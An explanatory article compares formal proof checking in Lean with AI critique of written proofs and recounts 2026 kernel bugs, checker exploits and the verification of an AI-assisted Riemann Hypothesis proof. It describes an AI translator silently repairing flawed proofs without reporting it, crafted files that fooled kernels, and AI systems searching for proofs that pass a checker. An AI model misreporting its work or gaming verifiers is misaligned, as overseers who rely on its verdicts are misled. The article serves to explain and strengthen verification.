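# Formal proof checking and natural-language critique as ways to verify mathematical reasoning

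## Two ways to check a mathematical proof

A mathematical proof derives a new statement from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems through steps that each follow from what came before. Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them. Two newer methods use computers. In formal proof checking, a person or an AI system translates the theorem and its proof into a formal language, which has exact rules of grammar and inference, and a small program tests whether every step obeys the rules. Software for this work, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, is called a proof assistant. In natural-language critique, a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) acts as a critic, reading the proof in ordinary mathematical prose and reporting errors, a grade or a verdict.

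Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025), in *Thinking Machines*, distinguish formal proofs from textbook proofs by their rules. A formal proof applies rules from an explicit, finite list, so a machine can always decide whether the writer applied them correctly. A textbook proof has no such list, and its reader has to understand each step before accepting or rejecting it. They think the usual name for textbook proofs, "informal proofs", is unfortunate because it suggests a deficiency, and a proof in prose can be perfectly rigorous.

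### One theorem, written twice

The sum of two even integers is even. A proof for beginners, *Prove that the sum of two even integers is even*, gives a reason for every line, and in outline it goes like this:

1. Let $x$ and $y$ be any two even integers.
2. Since both are even, there are integers $k$ and $p$ with $x = 2k$ and $y = 2p$.
3. Hence $x + y = 2k + 2p = 2(k + p)$.
4. The sum $k + p$ is an integer, so $x + y$ is twice an integer, which is what "even" means.

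Step 2 needs two different letters because the definition of "even" gives an integer for $x$ and an integer for $y$, and these need not be equal.

Lean's official tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, has the same argument for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. With the two variables declared explicitly, and with names that match the written proof, it looks like this:

```
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

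theorem even_plus_even {a b : Nat}
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) :=
  Exists.elim ha (fun k (hk : a = 2 * k) =>
  Exists.elim hb (fun p (hp : b = 2 * p) =>
    Exists.intro (k + p)
      (calc a + b
        _ = 2 * k + 2 * p := by rw [hk, hp]
        _ = 2 * (k + p)   := by rw [Nat.mul_add])))
```

The sign ∃ means "there exists". The theorem's statement ends at the `:=` after `IsEven (a + b)`, and the rest is the proof.

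Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, an idea known as the Curry–Howard correspondence. Just as `a : Nat` means "a is a natural number", `ha : IsEven a` means "ha is a proof that a is even". Lean checks a proof by checking that the object has the claimed type, the same sort of test a compiler runs when it rejects code that multiplies a number by a piece of text.

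### What the kernel checks

The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof. Before it runs, other parts of Lean expand the text above into a proof term, a single expression with every detail spelled out. Tactics such as `rw` (for "rewrite") are small programs that write pieces of this term so that the user does not have to. The kernel then checks the finished term rather than the text the user typed.

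Lean's kernel checks that the right-hand side of the definition of `IsEven` is a well-formed claim about a natural number, but no part of Lean checks whether that claim matches what people mean by "even".

The first `Exists.elim` uses the hypothesis `ha`, which states that `a` is twice some number. It lets the rest of the proof call that number `k` and use the fact `hk` that `a = 2 * k`. The kernel checks that `ha` is a proof of an existence claim, that the rest of the argument works for an arbitrary `k`, and that the conclusion does not mention `k`. The next line does the same for `b`, with the new name `p`. Together, these two lines correspond to step 2 of the written proof.

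`Exists.intro (k + p)` gives `k + p` as the number whose double is `a + b`. The kernel then requires a proof that `a + b = 2 * (k + p)`, which the `calc` block supplies as a chain of two steps. The first step uses `hk` and `hp` to replace `a` with `2 * k` and `b` with `2 * p`. The second applies the distributive law, called `Nat.mul_add` in Lean's library. The kernel checks each step and then checks that the two ends of the chain match the two sides of the required equation. If the proof had given `k + k` instead, the kernel would reject it even if every step in the chain were correct, because the chain would end at the wrong expression.

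Formal proof checking tests a proof's form. In a 1933 lecture that Asperti and colleagues quote, the logician Kurt Gödel observed that formal rules "refer only to the outward structure of the formulas, not to their meaning", so someone who knew no mathematics could apply them.

Because the kernel has so little to do, it can be small enough for people to examine closely. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, as a few hundred lines of code with ten basic rules of inference and three axioms. HOL Light uses the type system of its programming language to ensure that only the kernel can produce a theorem. Lean gets a similar effect by having its kernel check the proof term. Its tactics and other machinery run to tens of thousands of lines, but according to the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean*,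 bugs in that code don't endanger the result as long as the kernel accepts the final term. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the kernel's acceptance of a proof to be reliable, and it includes the kernel but not the tactics. Kernels are software too, and *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Lean has had bugs. This is one reason programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages to check one against another.

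### Sorry, axioms and Mathlib

Someone who cannot yet prove the last step can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then processes the file with a warning and allows the theorem to be used elsewhere. `sorry` relies on an axiom called `sorryAx`, which yields any statement.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, gives an example in which a user declares as an axiom that falsehood is true and can then prove 2 = 5 in one line. Lean cannot test whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, but it records which axioms each proof uses. The command `#print axioms even_plus_even` lists the axioms behind the theorem `even_plus_even`, including those used through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. The first makes equivalent propositions equal, the second picks an element from any type that has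 one, and the third makes related elements equal once a user has grouped them into classes.

Lean's editor shows a pair of blue check marks beside a theorem whose proof the kernel has accepted. If a user left `Nat.mul_add` unproved with a `sorry`, and the proof of `even_plus_even` used it, the check marks would still appear beside `even_plus_even`, according to the Lean manual's section on validating proofs. Only the list of axioms would reveal the gap.

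`Nat.mul_add` also shows how people write formal mathematics in practice, by citing facts already proved. This one comes with Lean itself. For nearly everything beyond school algebra, users turn to Mathlib, the main shared library of definitions and proved theorems for Lean. It has 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors, according to Michael Rothgang's slides (Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*). The kernel has checked the theorems, but it can confirm only that the definitions are well formed, as with `IsEven`. Mathlib's 60 reviewers and the people who use the library have to judge whether the definitions capture the intended concepts.

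### The same proof in front of a critic

A critic needs no translation and receives the four written steps as text, with an instruction to look for errors. We can introduce an error by changing step 2 to use one letter for both numbers: "there is an integer $k$ with $x = 2k$ and $y = 2k$." Step 3 then becomes $x + y = 4k = 2(2k)$, and step 4 still concludes that the sum is even. A good report on this version would read roughly as follows.

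> Step 1 is fine, but step 2 is not justified. The definition of "even" gives one integer for $x$ and possibly another for $y$, and using $k$ for both assumes that $x = y$. For $x = 2$ and $y = 4$, no single $k$ works. Steps 3 and 4 follow from step 2. The proof is incorrect because it covers only the case where $x = y$. Using a second letter for $y$'s integer in step 2 would fix it.

This report is useful because it names the place and the reason, and gives a counterexample that a reader can verify in a few seconds. But nothing in the way a language model works guarantees such a report. The model relies on patterns learned in training rather than a fixed list of rules, and a second run on the same text may give a different result. It might accept the flawed proof, since the algebra is right and the conclusion is well known to be true. All critic models share this limit, from those that return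 only a score to those that mark individual steps. Asperti and colleagues make a similar point about a model that would estimate whether a formal proof attempt will succeed. They write that it could guide training using little compute, but "would not be logically authoritative".

The flawed version can also be translated into Lean, but whether Lean catches the mistake depends on the translator. A translator who follows the proof faithfully will try to use `b = 2 * k`. The hypotheses only give `b = 2 * p`, so the rewriting fails and Lean reports an error at that line. A more helpful translator will write `p` automatically, since each `Exists.elim` introduces its own name anyway. The kernel then accepts a valid proof of the theorem, and nobody notices the mistake in the written proof.

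### Three questions

That last case calls for some care about what a verdict is a verdict on. One can ask three different things about a mathematical argument:

1. Is the theorem, as its author means it, true?
2. Is the written proof correct?
3. Is this particular step justified?

The theorem is true, but the one-letter proof of it is incorrect because the step that introduces $k$ is unjustified. The algebra after that step is fine.

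A formal check bears most directly on the truth of the theorem, but the kernel checks only whether a particular formal proof establishes a particular formal statement. Lean's developers likewise distinguish having a valid proof from what the theorem statement means. The result applies to the theorem as its author meant it only if the formal statement has the same meaning, a property called statement fidelity. Even the tiny example lacks this property, because the written theorem is about integers and the Lean theorem is about natural numbers, so the Lean version leaves out the sum of −4 and 6. Checking the written proof also requires proof fidelity, which means that the formal proof follows the written proof's reasoning as well as reaching its conclusion. The helpful translator's version lacks proof fidelity. The kernel can check a single step only if someone states that step formally.

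A natural-language critic, unlike a formal checker, reads the written proof itself, so it judges the proof and its individual steps directly. Its verdict is only indirect evidence of whether the theorem is true. A correct proof establishes the theorem, but a theorem can still be true when its proof is wrong, as it is here.

### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture, which Johannes Kepler stated in 1611, holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the face-centred cubic packing, whose density is $\pi/\sqrt{18}$, or about 0.74. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculation. The referees found the many assertions they examined essentially correct, but they could never certify the whole proof, and it appeared in full only in 2006, without complete certification. By then Hales had started a project called Flyspeck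 to produce a formal proof, which a large collaboration finished in 2014, according to his later reappraisal, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024).

The formal statement does not mention density. A packing of balls of radius 1 is a set $V$ of centres at least 2 apart. The theorem asserts that for every packing $V$ there is a number $c$ such that, for every $r \geq 1$, the number of centres inside a sphere of radius $r$ is at most

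$$\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c r^2.$$

Recognizing Kepler's claim in this formula takes a little arithmetic. Each ball has volume $4\pi/3$ and the container has volume $4\pi r^3/3$. Dividing the total volume of the balls by the volume of the container, and ignoring balls that stick out at the edge, gives a density of at most $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$. The second term goes to zero as the container grows. No program checked that the formula matches the conjecture, but the comparison is short enough for a person to do with confidence, which is a large part of why the formal proof is convincing.

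The formal proof establishes that the theorem is true but leaves open whether the 1998 proof is correct. Hales and colleagues say explicitly that they cannot claim to have verified the 1998 proof, because they formalized a reworked "blueprint" proof that divides up space differently and uses the computer far more. They revised the blueprint's text as the formal work exposed problems, and corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. They also report one error in the original that was more serious, in a part called the "main estimate", and that they had to repair. The referees of the 1998 proof had good evidence about many individual steps and were strongly convinced of the approach, but they could not certify the proof as a whole.

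Hales estimates that producing the certificate took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts, according to The Indian Express. One group of inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time to verify.

### How a verdict can go wrong

A proof-checking method is sound if it never accepts an invalid proof. If Lean is sound, no file without extra axioms can make it accept that `a + b` is even given only that `a` is even, because 2 + 1 is a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects every proof is sound. A method's coverage, the share of arguments on which it can return a verdict, also matters.

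A false acceptance, in which a wrong argument or claim passes as correct, can still occur when the kernel is sound. For example, someone formalizing the false claim that the sum of two odd numbers is odd might mean to define "odd" as `∃ b, a = 2 * b + 1` but leave out the 2. Every positive number then counts as odd. Since the sum of two positive numbers is positive, the formal statement has a valid proof and the kernel rightly accepts it, even though the intended claim is false.

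A false rejection occurs when a method declares a correct argument or claim wrong. For example, a critic might object that the original four-step proof never shows that $k + p$ is an integer, even though step 4 shows this.

An abstention leaves open whether a claim is true. If a user gets stuck on the last step because they do not know the name `Nat.mul_add`, Lean will show an error, which means only that this attempt does not work. Showing that a claim is false requires a proof of its negation. For the claim about odd numbers, once the definition is corrected, the counterexample 1 + 1 = 2 is enough.

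In a hypothetical class, students write 100 proofs of the even-number theorem, of which 80 are correct and 20 are flawed because they use one letter for both numbers. A critic returns a verdict on all 100, so its coverage is complete. It passes 5 of the 20 flawed proofs, a false acceptance rate of 25%, and fails 4 of the 80 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 5%. An AI translator produces Lean proofs that the kernel accepts for 90 of the 100, including 15 flawed proofs that the translator repaired without reporting it. All 90 acceptances are valid evidence that the theorem is true, but if they are used to grade the students' work, 15 of the 20 flawed proofs pass, a false acceptance rate of 75%. The remaining 10 are abstentions. If the teacher marks them wrong, the teacher falsely rejects the 5 correct proofs among them.

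### Why the choice matters for AI

Checking used to roughly keep pace with proving, because people did both. AI systems now write more proofs, and longer ones, than referees can check. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models on October 6, 2026. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. By OpenAI's count, 300 of the remaining 719 main results, about 42%, have Lean proofs. The lack of a Lean proof doesn't suggest that the other 419 are wrong, but anyone who wants to rely on them today has to trust a person's or a critic's reading of the proof.

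Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, objected in the same article to giving mathematicians a flood of unverified proofs to check as unpaid labour. She also warned against treating a Lean proof as the final word on whether a result means what its authors claim. Both complaints matter to anyone supervising an AI system whose work they cannot follow, because they have only the verdict to go on and need to know which kind of mistake it excludes. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that ran to some 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could read through. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib organizations certified "both the statement and the proof".

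## What it means when a proof checker accepts

When Lean accepts a proof, people usually conclude that they can rely on the theorem. They can if three things are true. Lean's logic has to be consistent, meaning that its rules and axioms never lead to a contradiction. The kernel has to apply those rules correctly. And the file that reached the kernel has to contain the theorem people have in mind, with no extra assumptions. Any of these can fail while the other two hold, and each has its own trusted base:

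- Consistency depends on the rules of inference, on the three standard axioms, and on the mathematical arguments for believing that they don't contradict each other.
- The kernel's correctness depends on its source code, on the compiler that turns this code into a running program, and on the computer that runs it.
- Having the right file depends on the target statement and every definition it uses, on the axioms behind the proof, and on the software that carries the theorem from its author's files to the kernel.

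Lean's elaborator expands a user's text into complete terms. It belongs to the trusted base only because it determines the formal meaning of the statement. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the checker lean4lean, explained on Lean Zulip (2024), Lean's chat forum, that the elaborator has its own type checker. He described the kernel's type checker as "a kind of backup plan" in case the elaborator has a bug.

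### Is the logic consistent?

Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a single contradiction in Lean's logic would make every acceptance worthless. The main reason for confidence in the logic is work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro that relates logics of this kind to ZFC, the standard axioms for sets. Their work implies that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" is consistent. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual operations on smaller sets never reach them, and ZFC alone can't prove that they exist. Lean's logic is this strong because it has an infinite hierarchy of types whose members are themselves types. Set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals for most of a century without finding a contradiction, so trusting Lean's logic carries slightly more risk than trusting ordinary mathematics, and the risk is of a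 familiar kind.

That argument was an ordinary written proof. As late as January 2026, the conference talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* described the theory of Lean's logic as "not yet completely understood" and noted that nobody had formalized the proof of its soundness.

The kernel often has to check whether two expressions evaluate to the same result. It can match A with B and B with C, yet fail to match A with C. On its own, this makes the kernel too strict rather than too lenient, because a failed match leads only to a rejection. But it means that two carefully written kernels can give different results on the same file, and it contributed to one of the bugs below.

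### Kernel bugs in 2026

Even a consistent logic gives no protection if the kernel skips a check. In 2026 people began finding such gaps with the help of AI models. A search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven kernel bugs in Rocq, and in July people found two in Lean within a week.

Patrick Hulin found the first of these with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, fixed it in a release on 22 July. The bug involved metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes a file, as tactics do. According to the release note *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, a malicious metaprogram could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, and therefore of anything, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Lean FRO didn't consider this a new danger, since such a metaprogram could already get a bad proof accepted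 in cruder ways.

The other bug attracted much more attention because it led to a supposed disproof of a famous problem, the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted this. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker for Lean, which is a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

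The disproof was invalid. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained why in a postmortem of 1 August, which skybrian's post on the forum Tildes, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length. The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, the natural numbers are built from zero by repeatedly taking the next number. In a nested inductive type, the building blocks contain the new type inside another one, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. For some nested inductive types, the kernel failed to type-check one of the arguments.

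Nanoda did make that check, but it had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the name of a type when a proof extracted one component from a structured object. Kumar's file exploited both bugs at once.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it as version 4.32.2. De Moura called the problem an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug by accident, because earlier stages of Lean catch the faulty argument. Getting past those stages required a metaprogram.

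Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and it had been fixed for a week when Gopinathan reported the bug in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair to Lean, suggested instead that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had recently become available. Hulin's discovery that same week fits this explanation, but two cases aren't enough to confirm it.

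Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He wrote that he wasn't gloating, because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants and might find a monstrous new one tomorrow. His title asks a good question, because not every proof assistant puts so much in its kernel. HOL Light's small kernel has no built-in support for inductive types. Code outside the kernel constructs them from the basic rules, so a bug in that code can make a construction fail but cannot produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel checks definitions of inductive types and generates the rules for reasoning about them. It can also have built-in support for numbers and text. All of that code is part of the trusted base, and it contained the bug behind the Collatz disproof.

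The same was true of another bug, which survived both July repairs. The page *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents it on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs many Lean checkers on the same test files. The kernel kept a record of expressions it had already found equal, but whether it consulted this record could depend on an irrelevant detail of how it had stored them. Because of the oddity about equality, the same comparison could then succeed one time and fail another, and the kernel could generate a wrong reasoning rule for a new type. The official kernel had this bug in version 4.33.0 and still had it in a test version of 1 August.

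Running the official kernel a second time would not have helped, because it would have generated the same wrong rule. Most kernels that construct the rule in their own way reject the file. Of the 18 programs on the test's page, 12 correctly reject it, including nanoda, lean4lean and the repaired official kernel. The four that accept it include an old version of the official kernel and a program that reads files without checking their proofs. One other program crashes, and another declines to answer.

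### Getting the right file to the kernel

In September the security company Trail of Bits published what looked like a very short Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Lean's editor showed blue check marks beside the new proof, even though it was nonsense. Trail of Bits notes in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* that the cause was "not a kernel soundness issue".

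Lean has a tactic called `native_decide`, which settles a question by running compiled code and then adds an axiom stating that the answer is right. For one function that cuts pieces out of a text, the compiled code gave a different answer from the function's definition in Lean's logic, so the added axiom was false. The kernel worked correctly, but the false axiom led to a contradiction. The company found the problem while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report, and another fix removed the remaining mismatch five days later.

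For this proof, the command `#print axioms` lists four axioms: the three standard ones and one that `native_decide` added. Anthropic's formalization of the same theorem uses only the three standard axioms. Anthropic (2026) describes the formalization as 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean.

An honest mistake can also put a false axiom into a library. In February 2026, users of Lean Zulip (2026) discussed LeanCert, a library that had assumed several statements as placeholders. One of them, a bound on the derivatives of a Gaussian function (the bell curve), was false. It had spread through the library until even a result about the logarithm of 2 depended on placeholders. The false bound appeared in the axiom listing. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, was pleased that Lean had shown so clearly what was broken. Johan Commelin, another mathematician in the discussion, concluded that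 anyone combining AI with formalization should aim for proofs that use only the three standard axioms.

But an axiom listing shows only the axioms a proof explicitly assumes. A proof that exploits a kernel bug needs no extra axiom, so its listing can look normal. The listing also doesn't show whether the theorem states what people intended.

Comparator, a tool launched in June 2026, deals with this last problem by fixing the target in advance. Someone other than the prover writes the theorem in a short file, with `sorry` where the proof belongs. The American Institute of Mathematics, for example, has a collection of formally stated problems that includes this one:

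```
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

The prover then submits a library that is supposed to contain a real proof. Comparator builds it in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the computer, and writes the result to an export file. It checks that the submitted theorem has the same statement as the target, that every definition the statement uses is the same in both, and that the proof depends only on permitted axioms. Then a kernel checks the exported proof. Comparing the definitions is essential because a dishonest prover could define `RiemannHypothesis` to mean 1 = 1 and prove a theorem that looks exactly like the line above. Comparator would detect the substitution, but it can't check whether the original target correctly expresses what mathematicians mean.

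The export lets a kernel check a proof without running any of the author's code. A Lean source file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it, whereas an export contains only finished definitions, statements and proof terms, which a kernel can check in a fresh process. This protects against Hulin's bug, which needed a malicious program running beside the kernel, and Lean FRO reported that comparator was not affected. It did not protect against the bug behind the Collatz disproof, because the faulty definition was part of the exported data. Lean FRO's release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that the bug "can be exploited even when using comparator", and recommends that people who need to guard against malicious proofs update nanoda as well as Lean.

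### How much a second checker adds

Checking a proof with a different kernel can catch bugs that exporting it alone would miss. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean FRO (2026) listed the official kernel, written in C++, alongside nanoda and nanobruijn, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. Anyone can submit another kernel to the Arena, which opened in April.

The Lean Kernel Arena tests whether a kernel accepts valid files as well as whether it rejects invalid ones. Its page *Checker "kiota"* records that kiota, a newcomer, rejected 95 of the 97 files that a correct kernel must reject and accepted 147 of the 150 that a correct kernel must accept, including all of Mathlib in 37 minutes. It declined to answer on the other five, so it made no mistakes. The Arena prescribes no right answer for 30 further tests. Results like these are good evidence that a checker is free of known types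 of bug, but a test suite can't rule out a bug that nobody has thought of yet.

The usual argument for using several kernels, given in Hindustan Times, is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The benefit depends heavily on how rarely the kernels make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that Lean's kernel and nanoda each wrongly accept one invalid proof in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept one invalid proof in a million. If nanoda also accepts a tenth of the invalid proofs that Lean's kernel accepts, both will accept one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

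Some checkers share mistakes. Carneiro's lean4lean handles inductive types with code carried over from the official kernel, and de Moura reported that it had the Collatz bug too. In July, acceptance by both kernels would therefore have been hardly more evidence than acceptance by one. The number of kernels that accept a proof matters less than how many of them were written by programmers who worked out the rules independently.

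The Collatz disproof raises a harder problem, because the bugs in Lean and nanoda were unrelated. The calculation above assumes that invalid proofs arrive at random, but someone who wants a false theorem accepted can search for a file that passes both kernels. One such file is enough, and its rarity only makes the search longer. An AI system trained against a checker may carry out the same kind of search without anyone intending it.

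De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel "still works", because fooling both kernels took two distinct bugs. That seems right, since a second kernel makes deception harder, and an up-to-date nanoda no longer had the gap that Kumar's file relied on. But the July cases suggest that bugs are getting easier to find, and a user can't know how many remain. The risk is much lower for a proof that nobody designed to deceive, because the two July bugs required a metaprogram doing something no ordinary user would do. For such a proof, one well-written independent kernel removes most of the remaining risk.

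A checker that has itself been proved sound offers a stronger defence. Mint reports that two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. These soundness proofs cover every possible input, including files designed to cause trouble, so a missing check like the ones in July would have shown up as a gap in the soundness proof.

Checkers with soundness proofs still require some trust. Someone has to judge whether the soundness theorem says the right thing, and the compiler has to translate the checker into a program correctly. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also implies that a consistent logic as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. A proof that a checker for the whole of Lean never accepts a falsehood therefore has to assume something beyond Lean's axioms, such as the existence of larger infinite sets. A proof assistant also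 has to check the soundness proof, which makes the argument partly circular. The Arena has a test file named con-leche that every correct kernel should accept. If this file contains the soundness proof, as its name suggests, then kiota is one of several kernels that have checked it, and the circularity is less worrying.

### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

All of these defences came into use in November 2026. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood "trivial" zeros. The zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found his proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as a Lean library, with a four-page note in place of the usual paper.

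HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese news digest, summarizes an interview with de Moura recorded before the announcement. He said that one should check such a proof by confirming the formal statement of the hypothesis and running the proof through several different kernels to see whether they agree. The Lean and Mathlib communities did roughly this within a day. In a statement on 21 November, reported in menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, they said they had checked that the formal statement of the problem is right, the library compiles, the theorem it proves is the expected one, and the proof is valid.

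The target was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described how they and others developed the theory of the zeta function there, including a formal statement of the hypothesis and a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. This history counts in the proof's favour because neither Alpöge nor Claude had written the definition for this proof, and people had already used the surrounding definitions to prove known theorems, which would probably have exposed a serious mistake.

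A proof this large also makes it hard to know whether everyone is talking about the same file. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* asks people who claim a result to publish a complete project that records the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so that others can compile it. Dozens of people independently compiled this proof and got identical proof files, according to *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, from the Slovak news agency TASR. They ran the checkers on an export, so any malicious code in the source files could not have interfered. The communities named the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron among their tools, along with others written in different programming languages.

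Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, report the details. The table lists his results and the kind of failure each check guards against.

| Check | Result by 22 November | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the library | All 175,187 files (17,374,215 lines) compiled without errors | Missing or broken parts |
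| nanoda | Accepted the proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds | A bug in the official kernel |
| con-leche | Accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds | A missing check in a kernel without a soundness proof |
| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules | Some bugs in the official kernel, though the two share code |
| Comparison with fixed targets | Two tools matched all five main theorems to their intended statements | Proof of a different theorem |
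| Axiom listing | Only the three standard axioms | A hidden assumption |

Lean4lean at first hit its limit on computation steps in five modules, so it neither accepted nor rejected them. It accepted all five after Sutherland raised the limit. He also tested whether other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis could be derived from the library's theorem, which is a sensible way to test a formal statement without relying only on reading it.

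When Sutherland updated his log on 22 November, an end-to-end check and a replay of the complete export in Lean's official kernel were still running. The unfinished replay is less serious than it sounds, because compiling a Lean file already sends each theorem to the official kernel, which had therefore checked the whole proof once. The replay would repeat that check on the export, separately from the author's code. Nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the exported proof.

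If the theorem is false despite these checks, either the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche each have a bug that let the proof through, or the fault lies in something they share, which could be Lean's logic, the export file or Mathlib's definitions. Passing all three checkers is unlikely even for a proof designed to deceive, because con-leche's soundness proof leaves so little to exploit and the checks were run after all of the summer's kernel repairs. An error in Lean's logic would affect far more than this one theorem. The definition of the Riemann Hypothesis is short, and specialists have read it. The remaining doubt seems smaller than for most long proofs that mathematicians accept from a journal, where a few referees may be the only people who have read every page.

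The library also proves a generalization of the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, for every modulus and character. These relatives of the zeta function describe primes in arithmetic progressions. Mathematicians conjecture the same property for much larger families of functions, which the checks don't cover.

None of the tools checked whether a person could follow the argument. Alpöge acknowledged that the proof uses methods outside his field that he doesn't fully understand, and he plans to work through it and explain its ideas. There was no conventional written proof for a referee or critic to compare with the Lean code. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in the same series of interviews as de Moura that, for him, an enormous Lean proof that nobody can read wouldn't count as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He and de Moura could still agree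 on whether the theorem is true.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that in early December the institute moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to one of "active" problems. This summary wrongly credits the proof to Michael Atiyah, so it is weak evidence until the institute's own announcement confirms the move. According to the summary, a solution must normally be published in a recognized refereed journal, though the institute's board can accept a less conventional form. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must broadly accept the solution, before the institute decides whether to award the prize.

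## When the formal statement is not the intended one

Comparator takes the target theorem as given, and Lean does little to show whether that theorem is the intended one. Lean reports an error when a statement breaks the rules of the language, but most wrong statements are still valid Lean.

How much harm a wrong statement does depends on how it differs from the intended one. If it is weaker, it is easier to prove, and a valid proof may leave the intended theorem unproved, so treating that theorem as proved would be a false acceptance. If it is stronger, it is harder to prove, but a proof also establishes the intended theorem. If it is false, nobody can prove it, and we learn nothing about the intended theorem from the failure.

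### Small errors in Lean

Lean requires a function to return a value for every input of the right type. Subtraction on the natural numbers therefore needs an answer for 3 − 5, and Lean's answer is 0. Here is a statement, without its proof, that looks like a harmless identity (ℕ is another way to write `Nat`):

```
theorem sub_then_add (n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n
```

When $n = 0$, Lean computes 0 − 1 as 0 and then adds 1, so the left side is 1 and the theorem is false. Declaring `n` as an integer, or adding the hypothesis that `n` is positive, would make the theorem true. The same convention can make a false claim true. The claim "$n - 5 \geq 0$ for every natural number $n$" fails at $n = 3$ in ordinary arithmetic but holds in Lean, because subtracting natural numbers there never gives a result below 0.

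Lean also defines $x/0$ as 0. This doesn't produce a contradiction, because laws such as $x/x = 1$ appear in Mathlib with the hypothesis that $x$ isn't zero. But it changes what some statements mean. In ordinary mathematics, $1/x$ is never zero. In Lean, that claim is false when stated for all real $x$, because $1/0 = 0$, and it is easy to prove that some real number satisfies $1/x = 0$.

Logical symbols cause a different kind of trouble. Suppose a translator writes the false claim "there is a prime $p$ such that 6 divides $p$" like this:

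```
theorem six_divides_a_prime : ∃ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p → 6 ∣ p
```

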